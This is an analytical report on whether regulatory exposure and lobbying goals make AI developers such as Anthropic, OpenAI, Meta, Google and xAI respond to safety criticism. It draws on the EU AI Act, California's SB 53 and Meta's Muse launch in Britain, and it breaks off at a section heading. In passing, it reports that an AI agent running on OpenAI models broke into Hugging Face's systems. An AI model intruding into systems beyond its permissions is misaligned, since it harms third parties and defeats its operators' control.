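# How regulation and the wish to shape it affect whether AI companies respond to safety criticism

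## The question, the companies and the three capitals

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did not sign the code.

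The same law binds all of these companies whether they sign or not. When the Commission released the names of the first 26 signatories, Euronews (2025) noted that Meta would still have to meet the Act's obligations. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta therefore gave up those advantages without escaping any legal duty. A year later, it did accept a separate European code on labelling AI-made content, according to De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*.

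One explanation for such differences is political. A company that governments can penalise, or that wants a hand in writing the rules, has a reason to make officials believe what it says about safety. It should therefore respond to safety criticism more readily than a company in neither position.

This is a hypothesis, and the 2025 signatures alone are a weak test of it, because signing a code is different from answering a critic. Each company also had other things to weigh, including its position on copyright and how it releases its models.

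### What counts as a response

Responsiveness here means a change in a company's statements, documents or conduct that criticism helped to cause. Take an invented developer, Northlake. Its critics point out that it tests new models for dangerous capabilities before public release, but lets its own engineers use them untested. Northlake could respond at any of three levels:

- What it says: the chief executive concedes in an interview that internal use carries risks too.
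- What it publishes: Northlake rewrites its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) so that testing must come before internal use.
- What it does: Northlake keeps its next model away from its engineers for three weeks, until the testers have finished.

Northlake gives up almost nothing with the interview and a good deal with the three-week delay, but outsiders may never learn of the delay. Published documents are the easiest of the three to study because anyone can compare successive versions.

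By late 2025 all five developers compared here had a safety framework. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares company policies with the EU code and lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Meta's version is dated 14 July 2025. Four days later its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU code, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. A comparison therefore needs to cover both frameworks and signatures, since signatures alone would miss Meta's framework and the five companies look much the same if only frameworks are counted.

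We also can't tell from a version number why a company made the change. The company may have already planned it, a law may have required it, a rival may have done it first, or an accident may have alarmed the staff.

Events in the second half of 2026 show why timing cannot separate the effect of criticism from that of other pressures. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the two companies' leaders called for tighter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models that fell short of their safety standards. Critics had long asked for that kind of restraint. But in July an AI agent running on OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI development platform. In August the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against model providers. *Takeaways for GPAI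 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the first formal requests, which the Commission's staff sent on 24 August. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

A close match between complaint and remedy is better evidence. Meta supplied an example on the same day, though the case concerned content moderation, not AI models. The Commission had provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing against a moderation decision. Meta has now made a binding commitment to add a text box for that purpose and to put its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks of the user, instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission's findings very probably caused these changes.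 It is harder to say whether the criticism or the threat of a penalty persuaded Meta, since both came from the Commission.

Comparing companies can help show whether criticism caused a change when a single case cannot. If rivals that nobody had criticised made the same change in the same month, the criticism probably did little.

### The two motives

Regulatory exposure is the total cost of what governments can do to a company (fines, orders, loss of market access, investigations), with the cost of each measure multiplied by its probability. In a hypothetical case, a 1% chance of a €1 billion fine adds €10 million to a company's exposure, while a 20% chance of a €100 million fine adds €20 million. The maximum penalty in a law is therefore a poor guide to exposure if officials hardly ever impose it.

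Policy ambition is a company's wish to influence the content of laws and rules, beyond complying with them. A company with this ambition may want stricter rules, looser rules, or one national law in place of fifty state laws. Outsiders can observe the ambition in submissions to regulators, lobbying and campaign money.

Both motives are supposed to work through safety credibility, which is how much a given audience believes what a company says about the risks of its models and its handling of them. Credibility can differ between audiences, so legislators in California may believe a company that the White House distrusts. An exposed company wants regulators to believe it so that they look at other companies first or settle for a milder remedy. An ambitious company wants legislators to believe it so that they take its proposals seriously. Responding to criticism is one way to earn that belief.

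Putting the two motives together gives four kinds of company, and the political explanation predicts something different for each:

| | The company wants to shape the rules | The company only wants to be left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can do it serious harm | It responds most, in words, documents and conduct, and takes up criticism that no law obliges it to answer. | It responds where a regulator can check and punish, does about what the law requires, and ignores other critics. |
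| Governments can do it little harm | It responds in public, through statements and documents that legislators will read. Its conduct changes less, unless those legislators can observe it. | It has no political reason to respond. If it does, the reason lies with customers, staff, investors or the convictions of its leaders. |

The explanation would be hard to defend if companies with both motives regularly dismissed specific, well-founded criticism, or if companies with neither motive made expensive changes as often as the rest.

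The table is a simplification. Exposure to regulation comes in degrees, and any developer that sells in the European Union has some of it. Exposure can also produce policy ambition, since a company that faces a burdensome law has a strong reason to try to change it. The link between ambition and credibility is probably the weakest. A company can influence officials through campaign donations or threats to withdraw a product, neither of which requires anyone to believe what it says about safety. If a company prefers those methods, its policy ambition doesn't predict how it treats its critics.

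### Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Under the guidelines explained in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. The provider is the company that puts the model on the European market under its own name, wherever its headquarters are.

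Article 53 covers every such provider. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and hand this to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
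- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models with systemic risk, so OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic each had at least one such model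 by the time the code appeared.

Article 55 adds duties for this upper tier. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", but the text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, does not spell out how.

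The code of practice fills in that detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. A provider that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Under Article 53, providers can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until a European harmonised standard exists. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which is slightly too strong because the article uses that phrase for harmonised standards. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with investigations, orders and fines. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

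California matters because most of the companies are based there and because the state legislated early on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Its main law on them, SB 53, dates from September 2025. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures by 16 November. The Russian-language report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) points out that the order created no new duties by itself. Within five weeks, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sent the governor detailed suggestions.

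Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI statute as of 2 December 2026, when Keith (2026) reported on a debate about whether it should, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Even so, the federal government has several ways to help or hurt an AI company.

Congress can override state laws, which is known as preemption, but attempts to do so for AI have so far failed or stalled. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House bill of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants "floor" preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand.

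The White House can also pressure a state without a statute. In February 2026 it wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that a bill on frontier developers was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Federal agencies buy AI systems, and the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may export and to whom. Congress can investigate, and after the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, incoming committee chairs promised inquiries into AI companies, chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

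### The five developers

The five companies differ in how they earn their money and in what they ask of governments.

- Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, largely to businesses, and campaigns for stricter rules. It has proposed that California's attorney general should be able to ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, and it is one of the backers of Public First, a group that put more than $63 million into the 2026 midterm elections, by its own figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.
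- OpenAI lives on ChatGPT subscriptions and on business customers. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) that opposes restrictive AI rules. OpenAI calls the gift personal, as Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes.
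- Google makes most of its money from advertising, and its Gemini models are one product line among many. It signed the whole EU code, and its quarrels with Brussels extend well beyond AI: in July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports.
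- Meta also lives on advertising, and has released many of its models for anyone to download and modify. It is the most openly hostile of the five to the EU code, which it said restricts innovation.
- xAI develops the chatbot Grok and builds it into Musk's social network, X. It called the chapters it did not sign "overreach", according to TechInformed, and it went to court over Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any judge had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. Musk himself spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, several times the combined outlay of Public First and Leading the Future.

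## Regulatory exposure: what governments can do to an AI developer

A government can penalise an AI developer only if its law applies to that company. The company's exposure depends on the size of the penalty, the chance that officials discover a breach and act on it, and how much the company relies on customers in that market.

Suppose Northlake, the fictional developer, sells a model in the European Union without testing it properly. Selling there brings Northlake under the AI Act. If the Commission has a 20% chance of discovering the breach, and a 10% chance of then imposing the maximum fine, the chance of a maximum fine is 2%. The Commission could also impose a smaller fine or order Northlake to withdraw the model. Withdrawal would hurt Northlake far more if half its customers were European than if nearly all of them were American.

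### Powers and penalties

Under the AI Act, the Commission has several powers over providers of general-purpose models, and it will normally use the mildest first. Article 91 lets it request documents and information, as it first did in August 2026. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either because the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission can appoint independent experts for these evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

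*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

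Fines come under Article 101. A provider is liable if, intentionally or negligently, it does any of the following, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out in full:

- breaks the relevant rules of the Act
- ignores a request for documents or information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
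- refuses the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission can fine a company solely for refusing an information request. It does not have to show that the model is dangerous, or even that the company tested it badly. This makes it harder for a company to avoid detection by keeping quiet.

The American state laws carry much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315. The table also includes two laws not specific to AI, because they explain much of Meta's recent behaviour.

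| Law | Start | What officials can do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Demand information, evaluate a model, request changes, take the model off the market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a safety framework, breaks its own framework, makes false statements about its risks or does not report a serious incident | $1 million per violation |
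| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general can sue over missing or false safety disclosures and unreported incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Digital Services Act (online platforms) | August 2023 for the largest platforms | Investigate a platform, accept binding commitments, order changes | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK consumer law, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | April 2025 | The competition regulator can decide for itself that a company broke the law, order changes and require compensation | £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

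Under California's SB 53, a large developer violates the law if it does not follow its own published framework. Before 2026, a company that answered a complaint by adding a promise to its framework risked only embarrassment if it later broke that promise. Now it also risks a lawsuit, which makes each promise more believable but may make company lawyers reluctant to add new ones.

### Working out the European fine

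The European Commission's *Article 101* states that the percentage in the AI Act applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. The maximum fine is 3% of that turnover if it is above €500 million, and €15 million otherwise.

The figures below are illustrations. The last column assumes a 2% chance of a maximum fine and leaves out smaller fines.

| Turnover | Maximum fine | Expected cost at 2% |
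|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | €0.3 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €3 million |
| €170 billion | €5.1 billion | €102 million |

The company with €170 billion in turnover faces an expected cost 34 times that of the company with €5 billion, but each cost is 0.06% of the company's turnover. The smallest company has the lowest expected cost in euros but the highest as a share of turnover. A maximum fine would take 15% of its annual turnover.

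Meta, which is close to the largest of these examples, reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025. That is roughly €172 billion at the exchange rate Reuters (2025) used that December, so Meta's maximum fine would be about €5.2 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's actual turnover for the year is lower. Even on the full $20 billion, OpenAI's maximum fine would be about €515 million, a tenth of Meta's.

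By this measure Meta has more to lose than most of the companies that signed the EU code of practice, but it refused to sign. Google, which had even more at stake, signed all three chapters. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains that AI Act fines depend on the turnover of the whole group, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025. The size of the potential fine does not predict who signs, since companies facing much smaller and much larger fines than Meta both signed.

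Dependence on the European market might explain the signatures somewhat better. A lab with €5 billion in turnover, all from one model and a quarter of it from Europe, would lose about €310 million in sales if the Commission took that model off the market for three months. That is twice the lab's maximum fine. Meta earns its money from advertising and could keep selling ads in Europe without its newest model. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore more exposed than their turnover suggests, and Meta is less exposed. But withdrawal is the most drastic of the Commission's powers, and probably the one it is least likely to use against a large American company.

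### Why signing and complying are different acts

A company can sign the code and then break it. It can also refuse to sign and comply with the Act in full.

Signatories may get smaller fines because Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account any commitments a provider made in a code of practice. But signing also gives officials a longer and more specific list of promises to check. City AM reported in July 2025 that Meta's Joel Kaplan complained that the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act. A company that believed this could take the threat of fines very seriously, spend heavily on compliance, and still decline to sign.

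Exposure should therefore predict compliance better than it predicts signatures. Anyone can look up who signed, but compliance is much harder to observe because the public may never see the technical documentation that a provider gives the authorities.

### How likely is a penalty?

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 working on compliance and 38 on safety. The 34 compliance staff have to deal with every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market. The Commission has proposed extra posts, and it can bring in outside experts for evaluations, but until the office grows it will have to choose its cases. Prominent companies are more likely to attract its attention, which raises the exposure of all five developers compared here.

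The Commission has had enforcement powers under the AI Act for only four months, so companies must judge the risk largely from its record under other laws. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies. The fine was little more than 0.1% of Meta's annual turnover, and the law allows up to 10%. Meta then offered only limited changes to a system that made users either accept personalised advertising or pay. The Commission warned in June that it might impose daily fines. In December, Reuters reported, Meta agreed to let European users share less personal data and see less-personalised advertising without paying.

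The €200 million fine did not settle the dispute. Meta could easily afford it, but daily fines would have continued for as long as the company held out. Officials can therefore have considerable influence over a company even when the fines they impose are far below the legal maximum.

British fines have been smaller still. By November 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, had opened 20 consumer investigations under its new powers and imposed about £12 million in fines, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026). The largest of the three fines announced that month was £4.8 million, for the furniture retailer Wayfair. All three companies admitted breaking the law and settled early, and each received a 40% discount. The discount shows how regulators can reward a company for cooperating whatever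 its reputation, though cases against retailers and gyms are a weak guide to how the CMA would treat Meta.

The American government also tries to discourage European fines. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission nevertheless announced another large fine against Google in July 2026. American pressure may have delayed or reduced some fines, which outsiders cannot easily see, but it has not stopped them. All five developers are American, so a general threat of trade retaliation does little to explain why Google signed the code and Meta did not.

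### Meta's Muse agent in Britain

Meta's launch of its Muse agent in Britain is a test case for regulatory exposure at a company without a strong reputation for safety. Muse is a personal AI agent that carries out tasks for a user, such as sending emails and buying groceries. Meta released it in the United States in September 2026 and in Britain on 24 November.

The product had already drawn much criticism. TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’* describes objections from child-safety experts and flaws found by security researchers. Some of Meta's own staff had also raised concerns. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* describes one case in which Muse sent a message containing random bank account balances. It adds that most of the reported problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

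British regulators set out their expectations in a joint letter to ministers eight days before the launch. They asked companies to contact them early, identify the legal requirements before releasing an agent, and check later changes to the product against those requirements, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Three of these regulators also dealt with Meta directly, with different results.

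#### Consumer terms

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned in March that consumer law covers the conduct of AI agents just as it covers that of people, and that companies could be fined up to 10% of turnover, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026). The CMA held talks with Meta in the weeks before the launch. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the talks led Meta to change its terms and conditions "to make them fairer", according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*.

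Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026), citing a report in WIRED, describes one of the changes, which requires Meta to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. The terms still warn that Muse may produce inaccurate information or fail to complete a task as intended. British consumer law already implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into contracts for services, so the new wording may have added little to customers' rights, though it makes the duty easier for them to find.

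#### Personal data

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public is affected because an agent that reads a user's inbox also reads messages from people who have never used Muse.

The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) does not list any product changes that followed. It says Meta has committed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, through which the ICO can examine the product as it develops, along with users' feedback. Data protection law still binds Meta, but the reporting depends on Meta's continued cooperation.

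Meta also kept a default that favours its own interests. Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless they find the setting and turn it off, according to its *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Meta says it first removes details such as names and phone numbers, and that it does not share conversations with its advertising systems. Users can also inspect and delete what Muse remembers about them.

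#### Money

Meta's largest concession was to withhold, for now, Muse's financial features from British users. American users can let Muse see their bank balances, investments and mortgages and ask it for personal financial guidance. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that Meta wants to add banking connections in Britain after it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs. On the day of the launch, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, warned that businesses are not exempt from its rules just because they call themselves technology companies. Offering regulated financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence in Britain, so Meta had an obvious reason to leave these features out.

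Meta turned down the FCA's suggestion of a joint test in the regulator's "sandbox", where companies can try out new products under its supervision. According to Media Drum World, the FCA's head of innovation, Colin Payne, said that such tests take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about Muse only in October. Meta launched Muse three days before Black Friday, and a joint test would probably have delayed the launch past that date. Meta replied that it had "engaged constructively" with the relevant regulators.

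Another experiment suggests what a test might have examined. Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer used the sandbox to let an AI agent buy nine small pizzas. The agent had per-transaction and monthly spending limits and never received the customer's account details. Muse asks for approval before every purchase, but it pays with the customer's ordinary bank card, which has no such limits built in.

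Meta complied where the law gave it little choice and declined a voluntary request. This is roughly what the political explanation predicts for a company that is exposed to penalties but does not want to impress its regulators. Meta's decision to join the ICO's reporting scheme fits less well, since it did not have to join. But joining probably took little effort and may have made formal action by the ICO less likely.

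### Binding commitments to Brussels

Unlike the terms of a voluntary scheme, Meta's commitments on Facebook and Instagram are binding. The European Commission made them so on 30 November 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Meta must simplify its reporting tool and appeals process, separate reports of illegal content from complaints about breaches of its own rules, and let users choose from common categories such as fraud instead of supplying a legal argument. According to The Brussels Times, it must also drop what the Commission called "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts that urged people to consult a lawyer before they reported anything. Meta has four months to make the changes.

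Meta avoided a fine from the European Commission by pledging to let users report illegal content in two clicks. DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* puts the maximum fine at more than €12 billion. Based on Meta's 2025 revenue, it would be closer to €10 billion, and the Commission has never come close to fining Meta the maximum. More realistically, Meta faced years of further proceedings followed by a smaller fine. If Meta breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it for doing so without first proving that the old reporting tool was illegal.

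The commitments took two years and seven months to secure. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and published its provisional findings in October 2025. In a statement quoted in Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*, Meta described the commitments as the outcome of "constructive discussions" and did not concede that it had broken the law. Other parts of the investigation, including those on deceptive advertising and disinformation, continue.

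The case also matters for AI developers because Article 93 of the AI Act similarly lets the Commission make commitments binding. Disputes over AI safety may well end the same way, with a detailed agreement and no fine.

### Do regulators succeed where other critics fail?

The British launch and the Digital Services Act case both suggest that Meta responds to specific demands from authorities that can punish it. But a regulator's request does not always work. Meta had promised the FCA that it would block illegal advertisements for high-risk financial products. During a one-week check in November 2025, the FCA found 1,052 such advertisements, and 56% came from advertisers it had already reported to Meta, according to Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* (2026).

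The difference probably lies in what the company has to do. Meta can rewrite its terms once, and the CMA can check the new version the same day. Blocking illegal advertisements takes constant work and costs Meta the income from them, and the regulator has to keep counting them. A company under pressure has good reason to offer one-time changes that are easy to check and put off continuing work that reduces its income.

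Meta sometimes acts without waiting for a regulator. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, a tool in its chatbot that could draw on publicly available posts to generate pictures. Users and the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and three days later Meta announced that it was discontinuing the feature. The Commission took more than two years to obtain a comparable result in its own case. The law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) attributes Meta's decision to widespread criticism and mentions no regulator's demand.

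The two cases are very different. Muse Image was three days old, and Meta gave up little by dropping it. Its users could see what was wrong, and many had their own photographs at stake. Most criticism of AI safety has none of these advantages. If a researcher complains that a developer did a poor job of testing whether its model could help make biological weapons, the public cannot check the claim, few customers will leave over it, and the remedy may delay a valuable product. A regulator that can demand the test results has a much better chance of getting an answer.

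Critics and regulators also depend on each other. Regulators with few staff rely on researchers, journalists and users to tell them where to look, and critics who get no answer from a company can take their evidence to an authority that can get one. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can lead the office to evaluate the model. A company that dismisses a critic may therefore face the same complaint from a regulator that can fine it.

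## Policy ambition: why a company that wants to shape rules needs to be believed

A company that only fears penalties can satisfy a regulator by complying with the law, but one that wants to change the law needs officials to take up its proposals, which they have no duty to do. Anthropic wants California's attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a dangerous model, and OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules. Both requests rest partly on what the companies say about their own technology, which few legislators can check for themselves.

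The argument that such a company will respond to safety criticism has six premises:

1. The company wants particular rules.
2. Officials lack technical knowledge and rely on companies for it.
3. Officials discount what they hear from companies they distrust.
4. Public criticism of a company's safety record reaches officials and lowers their trust in it.
5. The company foresees this.
6. Changing its behaviour costs the company less than losing influence would.

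The argument applies to a company only if all six premises are true of it. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would be true only about a quarter of the time. The premises are probably linked, so the real figure would be higher, but at least one premise can easily be false for any given company.

### What companies want and what officials lack

It can be hard to tell what companies want when they send detailed proposals to a governor. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from early 2024. The experts thought that companies wanted to look good and to have light regulation, predictable rules and the freedom to release their systems. According to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One interviewee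 said that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI. Northlake, the fictional developer, could therefore praise an audit bill in a speech while its trade association tried to stop it.

A company that wants no new rules needs less credibility. If it warns that a bill would drive jobs out of the state, legislators may hesitate whatever they think of its safety record.

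*A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament* (Bouwen, 2002) treats lobbying in Brussels as an exchange in which businesses give officials information in return for access. The European Commission needs expert knowledge most because it drafts legislation with too few staff and too little money to master every subject. Individual firms are the best suppliers of that knowledge because they work in the market and can answer quickly, while a trade association has to consult its members first. The Parliament usually receives a finished draft and has more use for an association that can speak for a whole industry across Europe.

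Bouwen developed and tested this theory through 126 interviews about financial services. In that sector, a bank might explain to officials how capital rules work in practice. The study measures access, which Bouwen regards as necessary for influence but not the same thing, since a company may meet officials and still fail to persuade them.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the same dependence exists in AI policy, where policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies that have their own interests. But other groups supply expertise too. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, government bodies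 and civil society organisations cited more research and more law.

This weakens the claim that officials depend on companies, though only for published evidence. Northlake's most useful information is probably its unpublished test results, which a count of citations would mostly miss. Officials can sometimes get such results without a company's goodwill. The AI Office, for example, can demand documents. But that power is better suited to enforcing an existing law than to drafting a new one, and most legislators don't have it.

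Officials also have reasons to cite comments they don't intend to follow. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments so that their rules will survive in court. A company cited throughout an official document may therefore have had very little effect on it.

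### Why officials discount what companies tell them

Suppose Northlake knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, but a lawmaker does not. She wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while Northlake wants them 10 points less strict. If she believed every report, Northlake would always report 10 points less than the truth, so she can't simply trust the number it reports.

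*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in this kind of problem, the better-informed side can in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under certain assumptions, communication is more informative the more similar the two sides' preferences are.

To put numbers on this, assume that every level of danger is equally likely and that each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rules and the ones it wants. The most that Northlake can credibly convey is then:

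| Gap between what Northlake and the lawmaker want | What Northlake can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Which of five ranges the danger falls in |
| 10 points | Whether the danger is above or below 70 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

The lawmaker sets the strictness of the rules at 35 if she hears "below 70" and at 85 if she hears "above 70", the middle of each range. Northlake wants rules 10 points looser than she does, so when the danger is exactly 70 it would like a strictness of 60, which is 25 points from either outcome. It prefers 35 if the model is any safer and 85 if the model is any more dangerous, so it has no reason to lie about which range applies.

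Economists call statements like these cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing just by making them. When the speaker's and listener's interests are too far apart, the result is what *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as a "babbling equilibrium", in which what the speaker says doesn't depend on what the speaker knows, and the listener acts the same way whatever she hears.

In this model, the lawmaker distrusts Northlake because its aims differ from hers, whether or not its engineers are careful. Responding to a critic would make Northlake more believable only if she took the response as evidence that their aims were closer than she had thought. If Northlake gave up almost nothing by responding, the response would be poor evidence of that.

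A legislator can also protect herself by listening to both sides. Rasmusen (1993) summarises a model by Austen-Smith and Wright in which two opposing lobbyists can pay to find out which policy voters support. The legislator sees whether each has done so, and each then decides whether to approach her. On average, she makes better decisions with lobbying than without it. A lawmaker who distrusted Northlake could ask its critics to respond to its claims and rely on those they could not rebut. Northlake would then lose less influence from being distrusted than the argument implies, provided its critics had enough information to expose misleading claims.

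Hall and Deardorff (2006) raise a more fundamental objection in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. They argue that lobbyists seldom try to change anyone's mind. They mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, political intelligence and labour that an overworked office can't produce itself. This would explain why studies find that lobbyists concentrate on their allies and approach undecided legislators less often. If Northlake lobbied this way, it would offer to draft amendments for a friendly legislator who was short of staff.

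Even a friendly legislator has to defend her amendments in public, so she needs Northlake's facts to be right. But she may not care that critics call the company reckless. On this account, accuracy matters more to a lobbyist than a general reputation for safety, and answering safety critics gains a company little influence.

Hall and Deardorff also doubt that campaign money persuades legislators. They point to an estimate that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180, which would make those votes almost free. Legislators also regularly give access to think tanks that have no campaign money to offer. The research predates super PACs, so it is a weak guide to what money buys now. The think tanks' access is better evidence that legislators value information even when it comes without money.

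### How criticism could cost a company influence

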